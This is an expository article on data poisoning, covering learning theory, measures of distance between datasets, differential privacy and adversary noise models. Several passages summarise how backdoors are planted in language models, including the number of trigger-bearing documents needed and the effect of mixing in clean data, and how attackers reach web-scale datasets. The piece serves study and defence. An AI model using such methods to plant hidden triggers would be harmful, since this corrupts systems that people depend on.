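# Learning from poisoned training data: flipped labels, added and deleted examples, and distances between datasets

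## The setting: a learner, a training set and someone who edits it

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through its training data. An attacker alters part of the data, and a developer trains a system on it that makes the errors the attacker wanted. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the first known case to 2006, when researchers misled a program that generated signatures for computer worms. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008. According to *Data Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020), messages full of words from ordinary correspondence entered the training set labelled as spam, and the retrained filter gave legitimate mail a higher spam score.

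Poisoning differs from evasion, also called a test-time attack. In evasion, the attacker leaves the training data alone and alters an input to the trained system, for example by wearing glasses that make a face-recognition system misidentify the wearer.

Theorists call whoever edits the training set the adversary, whether or not the edits are malicious. A guarantee that holds against the worst edit of a given size also holds against a careless annotator who makes errors in the same number of records.

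### Learning from labelled examples

Suppose a lender wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan. Each of its records of past borrowers is a pair (x, y). The features x describe the borrower, here only by annual income in thousands, and the label y is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if not. Supervised learning uses such labelled examples to produce a rule that predicts y for a new x. The records form the training set, or dataset, S = {(x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ)}. S is a multiset, so two borrowers with the same income and outcome count as two examples, and the order of the examples doesn't matter. Some training procedures do depend on the order, and *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) therefore assumes that it stays fixed during an attack.

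A prediction rule is also called a hypothesis, and a hypothesis class H is the set of rules the learner may choose from. The lender might allow only cut-off rules, which predict repayment when income is at least some number a. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) picks the rule in H that makes the fewest errors on the training set. The training set might contain ten past borrowers with incomes of 10, 20, and so on up to 100, of whom the five poorest defaulted and the five richest repaid. Any cut-off between 50 and 60 then makes no errors, so ERM needs a way to break ties. Here it takes the midpoint, 55.

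What matters to the lender is the error on the population, the probability that the rule mislabels a new applicant drawn from the distribution D of applicants:

L_D(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ y], for (x, y) drawn from D.

The training error only estimates this quantity, and the estimate can be badly wrong. A rule that repeats the recorded outcome for every income on file and predicts default for all others makes no training errors, but it provides no information about new applicants. This is called overfitting, and the usual way to guard against it is to restrict H.

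The standard test of whether a class H is restricted enough to learn is probably approximately correct (PAC) learnability, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. H is PAC learnable if, for every ε and δ and every distribution D, some fixed algorithm given enough examples returns a rule whose population error is at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. This definition assumes that some rule in H makes no errors, which is called the realisable case. Borrowers with equal incomes do not all behave alike, so the agnostic version drops this assumption and requires only that the learner's error be within ε of the lowest error of any rule in H.

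In their 2014 textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David show that cut-off rules need about log(2/δ)/ε examples (natural log) in the realisable case. For an error of at most 5% with 95% confidence, that is 74 records. The proof uses two strips of incomes, one just above the true cut-off and one just below, each holding a share ε of all applicants. If the training set has an example in each strip, every cut-off without training errors lies between those two examples, so its population error is at most ε. All n examples miss a given strip with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). The probability that they miss at least one of the two strips is therefore at most 2e^(−εn), which falls to δ when n reaches log(2/δ)/ε.

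For richer classes, the required number of examples grows with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d, the size of the largest set of points that the rules in H can label in every possible way. Cut-off rules can give a single income either label, but none can predict repayment for the poorer of two borrowers and default for the richer, so d = 1. Rules that predict repayment inside an income band have d = 2, and rectangles over two features, such as income and debt, have d = 4. A class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and ERM then learns it. In the agnostic case, the smallest achievable gap in error between the learned rule and the best rule in the class shrinks in proportion to √(d/n). *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) takes this rate as the baseline for learning without corruption.

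All these guarantees assume that the examples are independent draws from D, the same distribution that future applicants come from. Editing the training set breaks that assumption, and the strip argument gives an idea of how much harm this can do. Of the 74 records, about four fall in the strip just above the true cut-off. If an adversary deletes those four, ERM can place its cut-off beyond the strip. By chance alone, the strip would be empty in at most one training set in forty. If the adversary instead relabels the four as defaults, ERM has to place its cut-off past all of them.

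### Flips, insertions and deletions

The clean dataset S contains the n examples that the learner should have received, and the corrupted dataset S′ contains the m examples that it does receive. Three kinds of elementary edit turn S into S′. They work as follows on the lender's ten records.

- A label flip changes (x, y) to (x, y′) and leaves the features alone. If the borrower with income 60 becomes a defaulter on paper, ERM moves its cut-off from 55 to 65.
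- An insertion adds an example. One invented defaulter with income 60 produces a tie between 55 and 65, each with one training error, and a second invented defaulter settles it in favour of 65.
- A deletion removes an example. Without the borrower at 60, every cut-off between 50 and 70 is free of errors, and the midpoint rule gives 60.

Replacing an example is equivalent to deleting it and inserting another. A label flip is a replacement that keeps the features x and changes only the label, so the number of edits depends on whether a flip is counted as one change or two. Clean-label attacks, in which the adversary perturbs the features and keeps the label, are also replacements. *SAGE* (2026) describes these attacks as stealthier because each poisoned example still matches its label and passes an inspection that would expose a flip.

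Flips are a risk wherever labels come from people the developer does not control, such as crowd workers or survey respondents. Hu, Peale and Shen (2024), in *Multigroup Robustness*, give the example of response bias, which can make the answers of some subpopulations unreliable but not others. In a survey, people who misreport alter labels, and people who do not reply are missing from the data. *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem* (2023) studies such unreliable data without assuming an attacker. It considers every labelling that the errors could have produced, including errors confined to one subgroup, and checks whether a prediction stays the same under all of them.

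Inserting examples is the natural way to tamper with data gathered from the open web. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-2 on web pages linked from Reddit, using only links that at least three users had interacted with. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) points out that anyone with a few Reddit accounts could have added pages. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes two other routes. First, many image datasets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy expired domains on the list and serve new content from them. An attacker could have controlled about 40,000 entries (0.01%) of LAION-400M, a collection of some 400 million captioned images, in this way. Second, Wikipedia's official snapshots visit articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit an article just before it is copied, and the edit does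 not need to last. Even 250 tampered documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a large language model in a joint study by the Alan Turing Institute, the AI Security Institute and Anthropic, reported in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026).

People often have a legal right to have their personal data erased, for example under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation or the California Consumer Privacy Act. Researchers are developing "machine unlearning" to extend that right to trained models. Developers usually test these methods by deleting records at random. In *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, Cianfarani and Cohen (2026) argue that real requests will not be random, because people withdraw for reasons connected with their data and may coordinate, as in a "data strike". They trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures,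 then removed 9,000 and retrained it. Accuracy was 83.2% when they removed pictures at random and 81.6% when they removed those with the highest estimated contribution to accuracy. The difference is modest given that 36% of the data was removed, but they suspect that their approximate scores understate it. Malicious requests may also arrive mixed with ordinary ones, and *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (2025) notes that the ordinary ones could either increase or reduce the damage.

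Much smaller deletions can matter when the contest is close. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by the votes of visitors who compare two answers to the same prompt. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that removing 0.003% of the votes could change which model came first, and confirmed it by refitting the ranking without those votes. This fragility does not depend on anyone acting in bad faith.

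Flipping one label tends to affect a learner more than deleting one example, because a flip adds false evidence as well as removing true evidence. *Datamodels* (2022) supports this with results on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. For half of the test images, mislabelling 35 well-chosen training images was enough to change the prediction, and predictions were more robust to removing training images than to mislabelling them.

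### What the adversary wants

Jagielski and colleagues describe an attacker's aim with two distributions, one on which the attacker wants errors and one on which accuracy should stay as it was. An attacker who wants to make the lender's system useless puts the whole population in the first and leaves the second empty. Researchers call this an availability or untargeted attack. Jagielski and colleagues note that such attacks typically need control of a large share of the training data, something like 10% or 20%. They are also easy to notice, because a large drop in accuracy shows up in routine monitoring.

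An applicant who wants one particular loan approved has a narrower aim, which is to cause an error on a single point known in advance. Plain label flipping works well for this. Vassilev and colleagues explain that an attacker who controls labels only needs to insert several examples near the target with the desired label. Targeting a single point also breaks another assumption of PAC learning, that the test example is independent of the training data. Chornomaz and colleagues stress that this independence is lost once the adversary chooses edits based on the test example. A learner with excellent average accuracy may therefore offer no protection to a targeted applicant.

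An aim between these is to harm a group, such as all applicants from one district. The attacker needs to know only what the group's members have in common, not who will apply. Accuracy for everyone else can stay almost unchanged, which makes the damage hard to notice in an overall score. Corrupted records about other people can also harm a group that nobody targeted, by shifting the rule that applies to everyone.

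### What the adversary knows

In a white-box attack, the adversary knows the learning algorithm and all the training data. In a black-box attack, the adversary knows almost nothing, and gray-box attacks fall in between. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* studies an extreme case, in which the adversary knows the model's parameter values at every step of training. The attacker in Jagielski and colleagues' work sees neither the parameters nor the training set and can only add points, but has a separate sample from the same distribution and enough computing power to train a comparable model. An attack is more worrying if it succeeds with little knowledge, whereas a guarantee is stronger if it holds against an adversary who knows a lot, and most of the theory assumes the adversary sees all of S.

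Cianfarani and Cohen use an example to quantify how much seeing the data helps an adversary. The population consists of two equally common types of person, and the learner predicts correctly for a type as long as one example of it remains. The training set has about N examples, roughly half of each type, and the adversary may delete N/2. To do any damage, it must delete every example of one type. An adversary who knows the counts targets the rarer type and succeeds with probability close to 3/4, while one who has to guess succeeds with probability close to 1/2. Success raises the error by 1/4, because the learner must then guess the label for half of the population. The expected damage is therefore 3/16 for the informed adversary and 1/8 for the uninformed one, a ratio of 3/2. Watching the model change after each deletion can also help, but the largest advantage they show for uncoordinated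 requesters is a factor of only about 1.064.

Some learners choose at random among rules that fit the data about equally well. It then matters whether the adversary sees the learner's random bits before editing the data (public randomness) or must edit without seeing them (private randomness). The distinction makes no difference for the deterministic ERM in the lender's example, since anyone who knows S and the algorithm can compute the output.

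### How far the output can move

An example from Hu and colleagues, adapted here to loans, shows that the size of an edit does not by itself determine its effect. Suppose the lender considers only two rules, approve everyone and refuse everyone, and that half of all applicants would repay. Its training set has 1,001 records, 501 of them repaid, so ERM approves everyone. Flipping one repaid label leaves 500 repaid and 501 not, so ERM then refuses everyone. The population error is 50% before and after, but the prediction for every applicant has changed, including those in groups whose records nobody touched. How far can a small edit from S to S′ move the learner's overall error, a single prediction, and the average prediction over a group?

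## Distances between datasets

To bound the effect of edits to a dataset, we have to measure their size. Researchers use several measures, which can differ by a factor of two or more for the same two datasets. A guarantee that a learner withstands 100 edits therefore means little unless we know how the edits were counted.

### Counting edits

Hamming distance compares two lists of equal length and counts the positions at which they differ:

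d_Ham(S, S′) = #{i : Sᵢ ≠ S′ᵢ}.

The Hamming distance depends on the order of the examples. If the lender moves the first of its ten records to the end of the file, all ten positions change, although the data are the same. For multisets of equal size, the natural version is the replacement distance, the smallest number of replacements that turns S into S′. It equals the Hamming distance when both lists are ordered to agree in as many positions as possible. In OpenDP, a software library for differential privacy, it is called the change-one distance and is defined only for datasets of one fixed size.

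The symmetric difference also works when the sizes differ. Let μ(z) be the number of times the labelled example z = (x, y) occurs in S, and μ′(z) the number of times it occurs in S′. Then

d_sym(S, S′) = Σ |μ(z) − μ′(z)|, summed over all z.

This is the smallest number of insertions and deletions needed to turn one dataset into the other, as Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) note in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, instead treat the training data as an ordinary set, in which duplicate records count only once.

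The sum can also run over features alone. Now μ(x) counts the examples in S with features x, whatever their labels, and

d_X(S, S′) = Σ |μ(x) − μ′(x)|, summed over all x.

Hu and colleagues use this version, and their group distance dist_C adds a separate term for labels. If d_X is zero, the adversary can turn S into S′ by flipping labels alone, and the minimum number of flips needed is also a distance.

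The datasets S = {(a,1), (b,0), (c,1)} and S′ = {(a,0), (b,0), (d,1), (d,1)} have a symmetric difference of 5, because their counts differ by one for each of (a,1), (a,0) and (c,1), and by two for (d,1). Over features alone, the symmetric difference is 3, because the counts differ by one for c and by two for d. An adversary who can flip labels and replace examples, as well as insert and delete them, can turn S into S′ in three operations by flipping the label of a, replacing (c,1) with (d,1), and inserting another (d,1). Two operations are not enough, because each lowers the symmetric difference by at most 2.

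| Distance | One label flip | One insertion or deletion | One replacement with new features | Worked example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric difference over labelled examples | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Symmetric difference over features alone | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Fewest operations of any kind | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Replacement distance | 1 | undefined | 1 | undefined |
| Number of label flips | 1 | undefined | undefined | undefined |

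Flipping one label produces a dataset at distance 2 from the original when distance is measured over labelled examples, because (x, y) and (x, y′) are different examples, so the count of one falls by one and the count of the other rises by one. The distance over features alone, d_X, is 0 because x is still there. A bound that used only d_X would therefore imply that relabelling the entire dataset has no effect, which is false for any learner whose output depends on the labels.

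A simple identity links the measures. At each x, some labels may be too frequent in S and others too rare. Flips can pair these off until one side runs out, and each flip lowers the labelled difference by 2. What remains is the difference in the number of examples at x. If f is the total number of such flips, then

d_sym = d_X + 2f.

In the worked example, d_sym = d_X + 2f = 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. An adversary who can insert, delete and flip, but not replace features, needs d_X + f = 4 operations. An adversary who can also make replacements needs (d_sym + |n − m|)/2 = (5 + 1)/2 = 3. For datasets of equal size, this formula reduces to d_sym/2, the replacement distance.

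A guarantee for every S′ within symmetric difference r also covers r/2 label flips or replacements, rounded down. This conversion is valid, but the result can be much weaker than a guarantee designed for flips. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi's general defence protects at least half of the test images against nine insertions or deletions, which converts to four flips. Their variant built for flips alone protects half of the images against more than 300 flips. In the other direction, a guarantee against r replacements covers r insertions that come with r deletions, but it does not cover even one insertion by itself.

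### When the size may change

Differential privacy, a standard for releasing results computed from personal data, raises the same choice of unit. A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[M(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(S′) ∈ E] + δ

for every pair of neighbouring datasets S and S′ and every set E of outputs. When ε and δ are small, one record hardly affects the distribution of outputs, and for that reason privacy can also serve as a defence against poisoning.

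The strength of a differential privacy guarantee depends on which datasets count as neighbours. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) lists three conventions. Add/remove neighbours differ by one insertion or deletion, so their symmetric difference is 1. Replace neighbours have equal size and differ in one record, so their symmetric difference is 2. Zero-out neighbours are identical except that one has a blank where the other has a record.

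A table of counts illustrates the factor of two. If the lender publishes the number of borrowers in each income band, an extra borrower raises one count by 1. Replacing a borrower can lower one count and raise another, for a total change of 2, as *Differentially Private High-Dimensional Approximate Range Counting, Revisited* (2024) notes. The usual method adds random noise in proportion to that total change, so it needs twice as much noise to guarantee the same ε for replace neighbours.

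Replacing an example means deleting one and inserting another, and for algorithms in general the privacy loss accumulates over the two steps. An algorithm that is (ε, δ)-private for add/remove neighbours is therefore (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ)-private for replace neighbours. For example, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 become ε = 2 and δ ≈ 0.000037. Leaving δ aside, the probability of an output can then differ between neighbours by a factor of up to 7.4, instead of 2.7.

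Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025) show in *Beyond Membership* that the distinction between add/remove and replacement neighbours matters in practice. Most privacy software reports ε for add/remove neighbours. But someone who already knows that a person is in the training set, and wants to learn that person's label, is comparing two datasets that differ only in that label. To measure how much a model reveals, they replaced a target record with a decoy, which in one variant was a copy of the record with a false label. They then trained repeatedly on one dataset or the other and tested how well an adversary could tell which had been used. The leakage could exceed the limit implied by the add/remove ε, but it stayed consistent with the ε for replacement.

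The tested training method caps at C the length of each example's gradient, which is the adjustment to the model computed from that example. Deleting an example changes the sum of the gradients by at most C. Replacing it with one whose gradient points in the opposite direction can change the sum by as much as 2C.

Insertions and deletions add a further difficulty because they change the number of records. Replacing one of n loan records changes the share of repaid loans by at most 1/n, and n is the same in both datasets. When a record is inserted or deleted, the largest possible change still depends on n, but n is no longer fixed. *Optimal Variance and Covariance Estimation under Differential Privacy in the Add-Remove Model* (2025) describes this problem for variances. The number of records can also be sensitive. *Mean estimation in the add-remove model of differential privacy* (2023) gives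 the simplest remedy, which is to use half of the allowance ε for a noisy sum and half for a noisy count, then divide the sum by the count.

A guarantee for add/remove neighbours always implies some guarantee for replacement, but the reverse is not true. Suppose a lender approves everyone when its number of records is even and refuses everyone when it is odd. Replacing records never changes its decisions, but inserting a single record reverses all of them. The example is artificial, but ordinary learners also use the number of records, for instance to set the number of training steps. *A Bias-Accuracy-Privacy Trilemma for Statistical Estimation* (2023) mentions one workaround, which is to represent a deletion as a replacement by a null value so that the dataset's size stays fixed.

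*Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) observes that the definition of neighbouring datasets often doesn't matter, but that it does for sharp analyses of algorithms that train on random subsamples. If each record enters the subsample independently, deleting a record from the dataset only removes it from the subsample. If the subsample has a fixed size, another record takes its place, so the deletion becomes a replacement. *Avoiding Pitfalls for Privacy Accounting of Subsampled Mechanisms under Composition* (2024) makes the same connection between sampling methods and definitions of neighbours, and cautions against assuming that the two ways of sampling differ only by a small constant.

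### From samples to distributions

An adversary may also change the source of the data, for example by influencing which borrowers end up in the lender's files. The total variation distance between two distributions is

TV(D, D′) = ½ Σ |D(z) − D′(z)|, summed over all z.

The total variation distance between D and D′ lies between 0 and 1 and equals the largest difference between an event's probability under D and its probability under D′. Some definitions omit the factor of ½. Over the whole population, the distance that Hu and colleagues use for distributions of features is twice the total variation, so a reader who compares their bound with one that uses total variation has to account for the factor of 2.

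Every dataset also defines a distribution, which draws each of its examples with equal probability. For two datasets of size n, the total variation between these distributions is d_sym/(2n), which equals the replacement distance divided by n. So replacing a fraction η of the examples moves the distribution by at most η. Deleting k examples moves it by at most k/n, and inserting k moves it by at most k/(n + k).

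When two datasets differ in size, one kind of distance can be large while the other is zero. Adding one copy of every record in S gives a symmetric difference of n and a total variation of 0. In the worked example, the datasets share only (b,0), which has weight 1/3 in S and 1/4 in S′, so the total variation is 3/4.

Blanc and Valiant (2026), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, relate edits of the sample to shifts of the population. One adversary sees n clean examples from a distribution D and alters up to ηn of them. The other must choose a distribution D′ within total variation distance η of D before sampling, and the learner receives n draws from D′. Blanc and Valiant prove that a learner can use more data to cancel the first adversary's advantage, which is that it can exploit chance patterns in the sample. The learner collects on the order of n⁴ examples,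 with further factors for the precision required and the range of changes open to the adversary, and then trains on a random n of them.

The theorem also covers adversaries who may only flip labels, only insert examples or only delete them. Blanc and Valiant handle all of these by assigning a number to each possible change and requiring the average per example to be at most 1. A permitted change is typically assigned 1/η, so the adversary can change at most a fraction η of the examples. A forbidden change, such as altering features when only flips are allowed, is assigned infinity.

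### A count or a fraction

A budget of k edits is a fraction η = k/n of the data. For one fixed dataset a theorem can use either the count or the fraction, but the choice matters when n grows. A fraction suits the lender's cut-off rule better. The strip just above the true cut-off contains 5% of applicants, so an adversary who wants to empty it has to delete about 4 records out of 74, or 370 out of 7,400. A count is better for a nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the most similar record on file, because one false record with exactly the target's features will usually determine the target's prediction in a dataset of any size.

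Most work on poisoning language models had measured the amount of poison as a fraction of the training data. Anthropic calls this unrealistic, because larger models train on more data and a fixed percentage soon amounts to more poisoned text than is likely to exist. In 2024, for instance, Zhang and colleagues assumed that an attacker controls 0.1% of the training data. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), that is about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

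Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the alternative in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, the joint study with the 250 tampered documents. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, and repeated the two smaller sizes with half and with double the data. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and used three random starts per combination, for a total of 72 models.

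Each poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, a trigger phrase, and 400 to 900 random tokens. The aim was to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the trigger is present. In this case, the model was meant to write gibberish after the phrase and behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is, rose by more than 50.

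The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked as well on the largest model even though the poisoned fraction was more than twenty times smaller.

They found much the same in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. To make GPT-3.5 Turbo answer in German after a trigger, they needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. A formula fitted to these runs puts the success rate at

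(2/n)^(0.9^k)

for k poisoned examples out of n. At any given success rate, the required k then grows like log log n, and going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 adds only about five. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same range, so the exact form deserves little weight. The weak dependence on n is visible in the raw results.

For this kind of attack, the number of poisoned examples is a much better guide to success than their fraction of the training data. This is consistent with theorems that bound overall error in terms of η, because prompts containing the trigger almost never appear in normal use. A backdoor can therefore work every time and leave the population error L_D nearly unchanged. In a separate test on a model with 6.9 billion parameters, benchmark scores with and without a backdoor differed by at most one percentage point.

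Even the count leaves out factors that affect whether poisoning works. With 1,000 examples, the number of poisoned ones needed to backdoor GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 20 to 90 when Souly and colleagues cut the learning rate, the size of each training update, to a sixteenth. The order of the examples also mattered, though the symmetric difference is the same for every order. The backdoor almost disappeared when the poison came at the start of fine-tuning and a long run of clean data followed.

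### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which an attack gets stronger when the developer adds clean examples and the poisoned ones stay the same. Neither the number of poisoned examples nor their fraction of the dataset would predict this, since the number does not change and the fraction falls.

Researchers instructed a language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. They then mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 that the model had written for other users without the instruction. After training on the mixture, the model gave 72.0% of its answers in German when a prompt mentioned Michael, and none when it did not.

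Longer training does not explain the result. The same number of training steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German, and twenty times as many poisoned lists produced German at a rate of at most 4.0%. When Clarke and colleagues kept the total at 30,000 lists and varied the mix, the rate was zero with no poisoned lists, 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and zero when all of them were.

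Their experiment with handwritten digits is closer to label flipping. They took a small network that could already classify all ten digits and trained it further on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the false label 7, together with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The network then classified 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch raised this to 60.5%, while the network almost never classified test images without the patch as 7. Adding 9,000 more 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered it to 6.2%.

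Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean data resolves an ambiguity. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so nothing indicates which of them goes with German. Clean lists contain the task without the name and without the influence of the German instruction, which leaves the name as the explanation. They express this in a regression model, in which the share of the trait that the trigger brings out is

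L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 for clean data unrelated to the poison to 1 for clean data that match it in everything but the trigger. The constants measure how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task (a) and to the trigger (c). With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 matching clean lists raises L to 0.76, while adding unrelated data leaves it at 0.03.

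The prediction about unrelated data agrees with the experiment, in which replacing the clean lists with general instructions brought the German rate to zero. But a second language model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the trait from about 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data, which should be impossible according to the formula.

The two studies are compatible. The poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues displayed the gibberish openly, and even their smallest pretraining set held billions of tokens of clean text, so they never compared a mixture with the poison alone. But the German experiment shows that neither budget measures harm. The poison stays at 5,000 insertions while clean lists are added, η falls from 100% to below 5%, and the German rate rises from zero to 72%. η alone doesn't determine the rate either, since Clarke and colleagues found that the same fraction could produce a high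 rate in a large training set and none in a small one. A developer who tests a suspicious batch by training on it alone may therefore find nothing wrong with it.

A distance can still support a guarantee, because a guarantee covers the worst case. For a given S, the worst damage over all datasets within distance r never decreases as r grows, since a larger r includes every dataset that a smaller one did. Any particular dataset within that distance may be harmless. The worst case also depends on S, so a developer who has proved that 5,000 insertions cannot change a prediction needs a new proof after adding 100,000 clean examples.

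## Adversary models: malicious, nasty and label-only corruption

A distance limits how much of the data an adversary can corrupt, but two adversaries with the same limit can do very different amounts of damage. An adversary model therefore also specifies which edits are allowed, who picks the examples to corrupt, and what the adversary sees beforehand. An adversary who may delete any four of the lender's 74 records can remove all four in the strip just above the true cut-off. If the four deletions are chosen at random, the probability of removing those same four records is less than one in a million.

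All the models below start from independent draws from D and assume that some rule c in the class H labels every clean example correctly, so y = c(x).

### Corruption by coin toss

Random classification noise, which Dana Angluin and Philip Laird introduced in 1988, involves no adversary. Each clean example's label is flipped independently with some probability η below 1/2. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), call this noise benign because the features still come from the natural distribution and only the label can be wrong. For example, if everyone at a certain income repays and 30% of labels are flipped at random, about 70% of the records at that income still show repayment, and with enough records the majority is right. At η = 1/2, the labels are fair coin flips and learning is impossible.

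*Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (Shen, 2021) lists two harder variants. Under Massart noise, the probability that a label is flipped can vary between examples but stays a fixed distance below 1/2. Under Tsybakov noise, this probability can come arbitrarily close to 1/2 for some examples.

Malicious noise, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1985, keeps the coin and adds an adversary. The learner receives n examples, each produced as follows.

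1. Draw a clean example (x, y) from D.
2. Toss a coin that lands heads with probability η.
3. On tails, pass the example to the learner unchanged. On heads, let the adversary substitute any pair (x′, y′).

The substitute may be something that D would never produce, such as a borrower with an income that no real applicant has. Kearns and Li give the adversary unlimited computing power and knowledge of c, D, the learner's internal state and the examples so far. They withhold future examples only for convenience, and their results also hold against an adversary who modifies a fixed fraction of the whole sample. They had in mind "error bursts", in which transmission equipment fails repeatedly for a short time.

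*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an intermediate model called strong malicious noise. The adversary sees the entire clean sample and the result of every coin toss before choosing any substitute, but the coin tosses still determine which examples it may replace.

### Letting the adversary pick

*PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 1999) defines a model in which the adversary sees the whole sample and chooses which examples to corrupt, rather than leaving that choice to independent coin flips.

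1. Draw n clean examples from D.
2. Show all of them to the adversary, who also knows c, D and the learning algorithm.
3. Let the adversary remove examples of its choice and put in the same number of arbitrary ones.

The number of replacements must follow a binomial distribution with parameters n and η, like the number of heads in malicious noise. For 74 records and η = 5%, the average is 3.7. Blanc and colleagues point out that the number may depend on the sample, so the adversary can make more replacements in samples where extra corruption does more damage, provided that the overall distribution stays binomial. Other definitions, including Shen's, fix the number at a fraction η of the sample, which statisticians call strong contamination.

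With a single example, malicious and nasty noise are equivalent. With more, the nasty adversary can choose which clean examples to remove. Malicious noise also removes clean examples, but at random, so the remaining ones are still a fair sample from D. Under nasty noise, the remaining clean examples can be a distorted sample, which Shen identifies as one of the main technical obstacles to learning.

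Nasty classification noise follows the same three steps, except that the adversary may change only labels.

In agnostic noise, the adversary also corrupts only labels, but before any examples are drawn it must choose a function f, possibly randomised, that disagrees with c on at most a fraction η of the population. The learner then receives independent examples (x, f(x)).

This is the agnostic setting of PAC learning, interpreted differently. The lender wants to predict f if it describes how borrowers really behave, or c if f is a corrupted record of the truth. Blanc (2026) notes in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* that both ways of measuring error are in use. ERM achieves the lowest possible error when the target is f, but when the target is c, a learner has to randomise its predictions to do so.

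### Adding only and removing only

Some adversaries cannot replace examples and can only add them, or only remove them. The classic additive model is Huber contamination, named after the statistician Peter Huber, who introduced it in 1964. The adversary chooses any distribution E, and the learner receives independent draws from the mixture

D′ = (1 − η)D + ηE.

In the adaptive version, the adversary sees (1 − η)n clean examples and then adds ηn of its own. A random shuffle hides which ones it added.

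A subtractive adversary who commits in advance chooses an event of probability η, and the learner receives draws from D conditioned on that event not happening. For example, a clerk might decide never to file the records of borrowers in a certain income range. An adaptive subtractive adversary sees the sample first, then removes ηn examples of its choice.

For replacements, the corresponding adversary commits in advance to a distribution whose total variation distance from D is at most η. Blanc and colleagues call this TV noise.

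| Model | Permitted change | Who picks the examples | What the adversary sees first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random classification noise | Flip a label | Coin | No adversary |
| Malicious noise | Replace an example | Coin | The examples so far |
| Strong malicious noise | Replace an example | Coin | The whole sample |
| Nasty noise | Replace an example | Adversary | The whole sample |
| Nasty classification noise | Flip a label | Adversary | The whole sample |
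| Agnostic noise | Flip a label | Adversary, by a rule set in advance | No examples |
| TV noise | Replace an example | Adversary, by a rule set in advance | No examples |
| Huber contamination | Add an example | Chance | No examples |
| Subtractive contamination | Remove an example | Adversary, by a rule set in advance | No examples |
| Adaptive additive or subtractive | Add or remove an example | Adversary | The clean sample |

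### How much seeing the sample helps

The adversaries in the table who see no examples are called oblivious. They know D, c and the learning algorithm, but not which examples the learner will get. An adaptive adversary sees the sample before corrupting it.

Suppose an adversary may delete two of the lender's 74 records and wants to empty the strip, which holds 5% of applicants. An adaptive adversary succeeds whenever the clean sample has two records or fewer in the strip, which happens about 28% of the time. An oblivious adversary with the same budget removes 2/74 of the population before sampling, all from the strip, which leaves a little under half of the strip's applicants. A sample of 72 records from this altered population has no records in the strip only about 18% of the time.

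The lender can remove this advantage by collecting far more records than it needs. In a collection of a million, the strip holds very nearly 5% of the records, so an adaptive adversary who deletes a share 2/74 of the collection can no longer empty it. If the lender then trains on 72 of the remaining records, chosen at random, the chance of missing the strip is back to about 18%.

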